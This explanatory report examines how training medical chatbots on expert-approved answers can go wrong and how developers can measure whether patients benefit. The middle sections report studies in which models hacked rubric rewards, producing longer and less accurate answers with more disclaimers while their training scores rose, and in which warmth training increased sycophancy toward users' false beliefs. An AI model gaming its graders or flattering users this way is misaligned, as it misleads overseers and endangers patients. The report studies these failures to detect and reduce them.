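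Strict checking can also favour questions that the model already answers well, which teach it little. A medical panel might approve nearly all of a model's answers about colds and very few about the side effects of psychiatric drugs. The approved answers would be accurate, but few would cover the subject where the model was weakest. Developers can reduce this problem by setting a minimum number of approved answers for each subject and having experts write the missing ones.

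Sheen and Zhou also studied repeated rounds in which training updates the whole model. If the exact verifier is strict enough, each round shrinks the model's original error by a constant factor. This agrees with Yi and colleagues' result for an unbiased verifier. However, no panel of clinicians can measure the error in an answer exactly.

### From simple models to medical conversations

The general direction of these results probably carries over to medical conversations. A model trained on approved answers will write more of what its reviewers approve, and a kind of answer that repeatedly loses out will become rarer. These effects don't depend on the details of linear regression, but their speed and final size do, so the examples don't predict that a medical chatbot will go wrong after its second round.

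The mathematical model uses linear regression, which has a single set of true values, but a patient's question in a conversation may have several good answers. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that language may have no single "true model". A review panel may not have a single centre either. Reviewers who disagree about a case may pull the model in different directions, and the overall direction can change when the developer hires new reviewers.

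The models in these experiments were also small. The largest, Qwen3-8B, has 8 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 200 million. A modern chatbot has much broader knowledge, and a developer who starts each round from the original model and adds only a few thousand approved answers may change it very little. In the theory by Yi and colleagues, by contrast, each round replaces all the training data. A narrow medical model that learns mainly from its own approved answers would be closer to the conditions they studied.

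The biggest difference is that expert reviewers can edit answers as well as accept or reject them. Suppose none of the model's drafts for the invented woman who takes sertraline asks about suicidal thoughts. Careful reviewers would reject every draft, leaving no reply to her message in the training set. Filtering can only change how often a model gives the answers it already produces. If a psychiatrist adds the missing question to one of the drafts, the next version is trained on an example that the old model could not have supplied.

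## What do models learn from approval that reviewers did not intend?

Models can learn to earn approval without giving better answers. In experiments from 2026, medical models trained on rubric scores wrote much longer answers with more disclaimers and more false statements, while their training scores kept rising. Another study found that training models to sound warm made them less accurate. These problems can appear in a single round of training, before the slower drift that repeated rounds cause. Better graders and stricter ways of combining scores reduce the damage, but nearly all the evidence for this comes from automated graders rather than clinicians.

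### Approval as a sign of quality

Approval is an imperfect sign that an answer is good. Reviewers tend to approve fluent, thorough and careful answers, and good answers often have those features. But if reviewers approve long answers slightly more often, training makes long answers more likely, whether or not the extra length helps patients.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting preferences in an automated grader. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B on HealthBench with an ordinary grader, then repeated the training with a bonus for an irrelevant feature. Ordinary training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score reached only 44.4 with a bonus for using certain words, and 43.2 with a bonus for blessing the user. When the model got a bonus for praising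 its own answers, its score fell to 36.1, below its score before training.

A fourth bonus, for a particular layout, had no visible effect on HealthBench during the training run, so models do not learn every shortcut. They tended to learn a shortcut sooner if good answers already had the rewarded feature. For that reason, a model would probably learn to add a kind closing line easily. But the researchers chose the size of the bonus, and a human reviewer's mild preference might have a weaker effect.

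### Rising scores and false credit

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied graders with no planted preference. They trained a model on 12,519 medical questions, each with its own rubric, once with a weak automated grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the results but never supplied the reward. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria and the strong one on 92.1%.

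At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the training grader were rejected by all three panel models. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65%, so by the end most of the apparent progress was false by the panel's standard. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Larger models trained with the weak grader showed the same rise.

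The most common error, in about a third of cases, was giving full credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. For example, if a criterion required a reply to ask about suicidal thoughts and explain where to get help, a reply that only gave a crisis-line number might pass.

The difference also showed in HealthBench scores. The model trained with the weak grader rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. The weak grader's own scores were still rising, so a developer who watched only those would have had no reason to stop training.

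Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without an outside panel. They had the model write answers with access to the rubric, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. In the runs with a weak grader, this probability stopped improving at about the time the panel's scores peaked.

### Longer answers and more disclaimers

Better grading did not solve the whole problem. When the panel used the rubric to compare answers from before and after training with the strong grader, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

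| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average length of the answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The answers also met 60.4% of the criteria for disclaimers, such as advising the user to see a doctor, up from 25.6%, but their safety rating fell slightly.

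The likely cause is that 90.2% of the points in these rubrics were for including something and only 8.6% were for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. HealthBench is less lopsided (76.1% and 22.5%), and the decline there was smaller. Factual correctness fell from 4.78 to 4.36 and the overall rating from 4.64 to 4.41, while safety hardly changed.

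The judges' instructions to mark down padding and count false claims partly explain the low ratings. A longer answer could score worse for correctness even if each of its claims was as likely to be true as those in a shorter answer. That is still a reasonable way to grade medical advice, since any false claim could hurt a patient. A bigger weakness is that no clinicians compared the answers. The study also shows only a correlation between the rubrics' design and the decline.

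### When easy points outweigh the important one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that the main problem is adding up the points. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it with two sets of HealthBench criteria. They used the ordinary checklist for each conversation to measure what they call coverage, and criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, to measure appropriateness. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

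When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in verbose text. In another answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

The researchers could predict the problem before training the model. They edited its answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed, in points out of 100. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore lose its most important recommendation and still score higher if it named one more relevant item. Recommending an unnecessary, risky test did not lower the reward.

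They then tried several changes to the training:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Points added up, maximum length halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Points added up, critical criteria given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that count only if all are met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups rewritten, each with a condition that fails it | 36.8 | 35.0 |
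| Rewritten groups plus a criterion on appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but barely improved appropriateness, so a length penalty alone would not fix the underlying problem. Grouping helped much more because easy points could no longer make up for a missing decision in the same group. The extra criterion in the last row, which required the reply to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person, also helped when points were simply added up (34.2). Even the best version scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness, though it covered more of the checklist.

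For the invented woman who takes sertraline, adding a line that urged her to get help today raised the original draft's score on her rubric from −9% to 26%. If that criterion were grouped with the direct question about suicide, so that a reply earned credit only for meeting both, the score would return to −9%. The drawback of grouping is that a partial improvement earns nothing. Grouped criteria also have several parts, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that automated graders often give credit too easily on such criteria.

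These scores came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with each other. A grader from the same family as the one used in training recorded a much smaller fall in appropriateness, from 78.0 to 69.8. This is a good reason to check a trained model with a grader from another company.

Supervised fine-tuning did not cause the same collapse. When the researchers trained the model to copy answers that had scored best out of six on their rubrics, appropriateness rose to 66.3. Picking the best of six answers optimises for the rubric far less than rewarding a model over some 150,000 attempts, as the reinforcement learning runs did. Approved answers may therefore be safer as examples to copy than as the basis of a score to maximise, although copying also lowered the model's accuracy on medical exam questions by 5.7 points.

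### Penalties for false and needless statements

A reward can also take account of what an answer should have left out. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, combine two measures. Recall is the weighted share of the rubric that an answer covers. Precision is the share of its sentences that are both correct and necessary. The reward, called FORK, is in its simplest form:

reward = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

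If either recall or precision is close to zero, so is the reward. An answer with 90% recall and 10% precision would score 18%, whereas a simple average would give it 50%.

The researchers compared this reward with simpler remedies on medical questions. GPT-5.4, which did not see the rubric, graded the answers and compared each with the untrained model's answer.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length in characters | Preferred to untrained model |
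|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | |
| Standard rubric score | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| More weight on avoiding faults | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The two general criteria required every part of an answer to be necessary and factually correct. They hardly helped, perhaps because two items carry little weight in a long checklist. FORK checks every sentence, so each addition can lower the score. On HealthBench, FORK raised the preference rate from 7.1% to 74.1% with almost the same recall as the standard score.

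This is the most promising result for a single score, but it depends on a good rubric. FORK counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps to meet a criterion. If the rubric for the invented patient had no criterion about suicide, a sentence asking about it would count as padding and lower the reward. The grader must also recognise false statements. The grader used in training agreed only moderately with stronger models on necessity (a correlation of 0.53) and more closely on factual correctness (0.70).

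### Reviewers who see the draft first

Human reviewers can be misled too, especially if they read a model's suggestion before forming their own view. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* was a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the trial gave six invented cases to 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course. ChatGPT's suggestions were correct for one group, but the researchers had inserted serious errors into some of the other group's suggestions. The physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% of each group did.

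AI-Rx, a physician's newsletter, reports that the errors were in three of the six cases and that the physicians could reject any suggestion. Those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the three with errors would be about 23 points.

The trial shows that trained physicians who were fully free to disagree often failed to make up for a model's mistakes. It doesn't show that bad advice is worse than none, because the comparison group had correct advice, and some of the gap may come from that advice helping them. Reviewers who correct drafts may be more influenced by a model's mistakes than these physicians were, since they have to read the model's version.

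Reviewers who correct a draft may leave errors they would avoid if they wrote the answer from scratch. A psychiatrist writing to the invented woman has to decide what she most needs to hear, and would probably address her remark about the baby first. A psychiatrist correcting the draft starts with a reply about ibuprofen and looks for mistakes in it. Every medical statement is true, so the reviewer might adjust the dose advice slightly, remove the congratulations and approve the rest. The model would then be trained on the reply as if the missing question were an expert's choice.

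As a simple precaution, reviewers could read the patient's message and note what a safe reply must include before opening the draft. If this took a minute per answer, three reviewers who each graded 1,000 answers would spend 50 more hours in total, which would cost $6,500 at the pay assumed earlier. Developers could also have experts write a small sample of replies from scratch and compare them with the corrected drafts to see what the drafts lack. Drafts are still worth using, since clinicians' revisions of AI drafts earned much higher empathy ratings in the intensive care study than texts written by clinicians or AI alone.

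### Training a model to be warm

Improving one quality can make another worse, even when the training examples seem harmless. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer without changing their facts or meaning. They checked a random 50 of the rewrites, fine-tuned five models on the warmer replies, and tested the models on questions with definite answers.

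The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models on every test, by an average of 7.4 percentage points overall and 8.6 points on medical exam questions. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is well above the overall average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness. It was 11 points when users stated a false belief, because the warm models were more likely to affirm the belief.

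Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but the average increase fell only to 7.0 points after adjusting for length. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not damaged their general ability. The researchers also fine-tuned some models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these stayed about as accurate as the originals or improved. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), included two models in that comparison, and the journal version added GPT-4o.

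No experts approved the replies in this study, but the same problem could arise in a review loop. If the rewritten replies did keep the facts, a careful reviewer could have approved each one, and the models trained on them would still have become less accurate. A developer who fine-tunes a model on clinicians' kindest answers should therefore retest its accuracy, including on messages from sad or mistaken users.

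Warmth may not always make a model less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rewarding warmth and accuracy together or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. The plain reply to the invented woman would be such an example if it began with "I'm glad you told me."

### One score for two replies

A single combined score can favour a warm reply even when the reviewer has noticed that it is dangerous. Suppose a reviewer scores the warm and plain replies to the invented woman on five qualities, from 1 to 5:

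| Quality | Warm reply | Plain reply |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 5 |
| Clarity | 5 | 5 |
| Makes her feel understood | 5 | 2 |
| Makes her feel cared for | 5 | 3 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 4.2 | 4.0 |

The reviewer gave the warm reply the lowest possible safety score, but it still ranks first on the average score because two overlapping questions are about empathy and only one is about safety. Training on that average would teach the model to comfort her without asking about suicide.

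Giving safety more than 1.25 times the weight of each other quality would fix this example by making the plain reply win. But each extra empathy question on which the replies differ by three points raises that threshold by 0.75, so the right weight depends on how many other questions the form has.

A minimum safety score avoids this problem. If any reply that scores below 3 on safety gets zero overall, the warm reply scores 0 and the plain one still scores 4.0, however many empathy questions there are. The developer can then use warmth to choose between replies that meet the minimum.

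A minimum can also leave a model with nothing to learn from. If all eight of its replies to the woman fail, they all score zero, and a method that compares them can't favour any. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar problem after merging each rubric into one all-or-nothing requirement, with all the replies in about two thirds of the groups receiving the same reward. When every reply fails, an expert would have to write a safe one.

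Developers should also keep the separate scores after combining them. If average warmth rises from 3.5 to 4.5 while safety falls from 4.5 to 4.0, the combined score improves, and the drop in safety is visible only in the separate scores.

### Choosing answers that expose a shortcut

Experts could look for shortcuts by reading the answers whose training scores rose most, the longest answers, and those on which two unrelated graders disagree. They should first read them without the rubric, because the model may have learned to exploit the rubric.

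Developers can also test the reviewers before training a model on their grades. The edits in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* would work for testing people as well as automated graders. For the invented patient, one group of reviewers could grade the plain reply as written, a second the same reply without the question about suicide, and a third the plain reply with two extra sentences of sympathy. If the sympathy raises the average grade by more than the missing question lowers it, a model trained on those grades could score higher by adding sympathy and leaving out the question.

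## How can one tell whether another round of training has helped patients?

A developer can test whether a new version of a model writes better answers by giving it new questions and having new reviewers grade the answers. To find out whether it helps patients, the developer also has to study the people who use it. In two large studies at Kenyan clinics, experts found fewer faults in care when clinicians had help from a language model, but patients did not recover measurably better.

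### Why a higher score can mislead

A higher score may only show that the model has learned to do well on the test. This can happen when training and testing use the same reviewers, rubric or source of questions.

If the same reviewers grade answers in both training and testing, they miss the same faults both times. If both use the same rubric, reward hacking can look like progress. If both draw questions from the same source, the model scores better because the material is familiar, as in the ClinAlign experiment, where a small model made no lasting gain on questions it had not trained on.

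### A test that training has not touched

The developer should set aside test questions before training starts. These should be real messages from patients, with no spelling corrected and no missing facts filled in. Messages from a later month or a different clinic than the training questions are best, because they are less likely to be near copies of those questions.

Reusing test questions also makes the scores less reliable. If a developer tries ten versions on the same questions and releases the one with the highest score, that score will probably be too high, because the version was chosen partly by luck. Using new questions for every test doesn't remove the problem entirely. If ten rounds of training change nothing, there is still about a 22% chance (1 − 0.975¹⁰) that at least one will look like a significant improvement. The developer should choose a version with one set of questions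 and measure its performance with another.

The reviewers should not have graded or corrected the training answers, written the rubric or advised on the model's guidelines. They still need blinding and calibration, and the new panel should include a specialty that the old one lacked.

Specialists should grade a mixture of answers from the new version, the previous version and the original model. Comparing the new version with the previous one shows what the latest round changed, and comparing it with the original can reveal a slow decline. If the share of unacceptable answers rises by half a percentage point in each of six rounds, each comparison with the previous version will probably fail to detect the rise, even though it totals three points.

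Emergencies and rare conditions need separate results. In this invented test, the new version looks better overall but fails twice as often in emergencies:

| Questions | Unacceptable answers, previous version | Unacceptable answers, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies (50) | 5 (10%) | 10 (20%) |
| All others (1,300) | 130 (10%) | 85 (6.5%) |
| Total (1,350) | 135 (10%) | 95 (7%) |

With only 50 emergencies, the rise from 5 to 10 could be due to chance, so the developer should add more emergencies and keep the extra ones out of the overall average.

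### How many answers to grade

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of answers needed is roughly:

answers per version = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two versions' rates of unacceptable answers, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. Detecting a fall from 10% to 7% requires 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0651) ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,350 answers per version. With three reviewers per answer, at the pay and pace assumed earlier, grading both versions would cost about $70,000. A test with 200 answers per version would be much cheaper but detect the improvement only about 19% of the time.

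Testing both versions of the model on the same questions can save work. If the old version gets 10% of answers wrong, and the new one corrects 5 of every 100 answers but introduces errors in 2 others, the error rate falls to 7%. About 610 questions are enough to detect that drop.

Grading mistakes further increase the number of answers needed. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of unacceptable answers and wrongly reject 5% of acceptable ones. If the true rates of unacceptable answers were 10% and 7%, reviewers would measure about 11.5% and 9.6%. Detecting that smaller gap would take about 3,900 answers per version if each version answered different questions.

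Dangerous answers are harder to count because they are rare. If 1% of a model's answers were dangerous, the chance of finding none among 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none among 300 is therefore compatible with a rate of about 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 answers with no dangerous ones. Showing that a new version has halved the rate from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000 takes about 23,500 answers from each version.

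### From a good answer to a good decision

Even a well-designed test of answers leaves out the person who reads them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study by Bean and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, found that the models did well alone but members of the public who used them did not. Someone who consults a chatbot has to decide what to mention, understand the reply and act on it, and a reviewer who grades a finished answer sees none of this. The study is a strong reason not to use a model's own score to predict how well its users will do. It does not show whether another round of expert-reviewed training would narrow the gap between the models' results and their users' results.

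Users may also struggle to recognise the better answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians' ratings clearly separated three chatbots, while ten laypeople gave all three similarly favourable ratings.

A strong model doesn't always help doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 did well on diagnostic problems by itself but did not significantly improve the reasoning of physicians who had access to it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. But citations that seemed to support the model's answer made physicians not only more likely to adopt correct advice (77% against 34%) but also much less likely to resist wrong advice (35% against 92%). Reviewers might well prefer a version that adds citations, even though its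 remaining mistakes would be more persuasive.

### The Penda Health studies

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studies AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, treat most patients there. As an officer fills in a patient's record, GPT-4o checks it and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to read a red warning before continuing but can ignore the advice. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers, and the study covers nearly 40,000 visits. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

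A panel of 108 physicians graded the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it during the main study period. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of those in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered, so the calls were a weak test of whether the tool helped patients.

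The physicians' ratings may overstate the benefit because the physicians saw only the records, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. The tool encouraged officers to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it.

Automated graders found a larger benefit than the physicians did. GPT-4.1 counted 21.5% fewer treatment errors and OpenAI's o3 counted 19.1% fewer, while the physicians counted 12.7% fewer. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law may explain the gap: a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it. A language model had already prompted officers to correct these records before other language models graded them. A review loop has the same weakness if similar models supply both the training reward and the final score.

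The results also depended on how officers used the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be due to chance. The effect grew after Penda made the tool faster and coached officers to act on its warnings. Grading only the text of the warnings would not have shown this change.

Patients' behaviour is also an imperfect measure of whether care helped them. Those who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate medication (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted.

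*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues at the same clinics, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an almost identical tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Its main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to emergency care or a missed diagnosis. The failure rate was 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

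Experts again preferred the records of officers who had the tool. Across 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool. But among patients with a fever, antibiotic treatment, including decisions to withhold it, was correct for 42% with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit from the tool. They add that detecting modest changes in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Both Penda studies tested a general model with special instructions for advising clinicians, rather than a chatbot trained on approved answers to talk to patients directly.

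### Reviewers who had met the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians who had examined patients with reviewers who had only read about them. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, read a language model's feedback and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the patient independently, and later graded the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

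These physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. But the health workers reported after 95% of visits that the feedback had helped them provide better care.

Academic physicians also reviewed the written notes for 59 of the patients. In their view, the feedback reduced the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points. The physicians who had examined those patients saw a reduction of only 3.6 points, which could be due to chance.

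Most of the disagreement seemed to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, while the physicians on site may have known which patients were unlikely to keep to a more demanding treatment. The study doesn't establish who was right, partly because the researchers picked cases with severe or changed ratings, and partly because no patient received treatment based on the health workers' plans. It does show that reviewers can see a clear improvement on paper when a physician who met the patient sees little.

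### The Therabot trial

Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, provides the most encouraging evidence that a model trained on experts' work can help patients. A team that included a psychiatrist and a psychologist wrote simulated therapy sessions to train it, according to *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025). *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested it with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder.

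National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that after four weeks, scores on a 27-point depression questionnaire had fallen by 6.1 points among people who used Therabot and by 2.6 among people on a waiting list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot.

Staff read Therabot's messages after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The 106 people in the Therabot group sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,600 total. If each message got one reply, staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,100. A test of 300 randomly chosen replies would have had a 13% chance of including at least one of the corrected replies.

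The improvement was therefore seen with a chatbot that had staff support, and some of it may have come from attention or hope, since people on the waiting list knew they were waiting. The trial also had no group that used the same model without the experts' dialogues, so we can't tell what those dialogues contributed. Because people wrote the dialogues, Therabot is also poor evidence about training a model on its own approved answers.

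Later results with other chatbots are less encouraging. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* compared an AI therapy tool with digital workbooks. People engaged more with the AI tool, but over six weeks their symptoms improved no more than with the workbooks. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, reports this lack of benefit in women around the time of birth, the group the invented patient belongs to.

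### Comparing two versions in use

A direct test would randomly assign people to the old or the new version and track their outcomes. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in a pilot study, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, which assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. A developer could replace ChatGPT with the previous version of its own model.

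Such a trial would have to be large to detect a change in symptoms. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* describes a pooled analysis of 18 studies in which chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.26 standard deviations compared with control groups. One more round of training would probably make a smaller difference than having a chatbot at all. For 80% power, the number of people needed is about:

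people per group = 15.7 ÷ (difference in standard deviations)²

Detecting a difference of 0.26 takes about 230 people per group, and detecting a difference of 0.1 takes 1,570. Few developers could run a trial of that size after every round, so it makes more sense to save such trials for major changes.

Between those trials, a developer could measure what people understood and what they did next, which takes days instead of weeks. For someone like the invented woman, the researchers would record whether she told anyone that day about her thoughts. Staff would also need to check replies to people at risk before the chatbot sent them, because Therabot's staff could correct a bad reply only after someone had received it.
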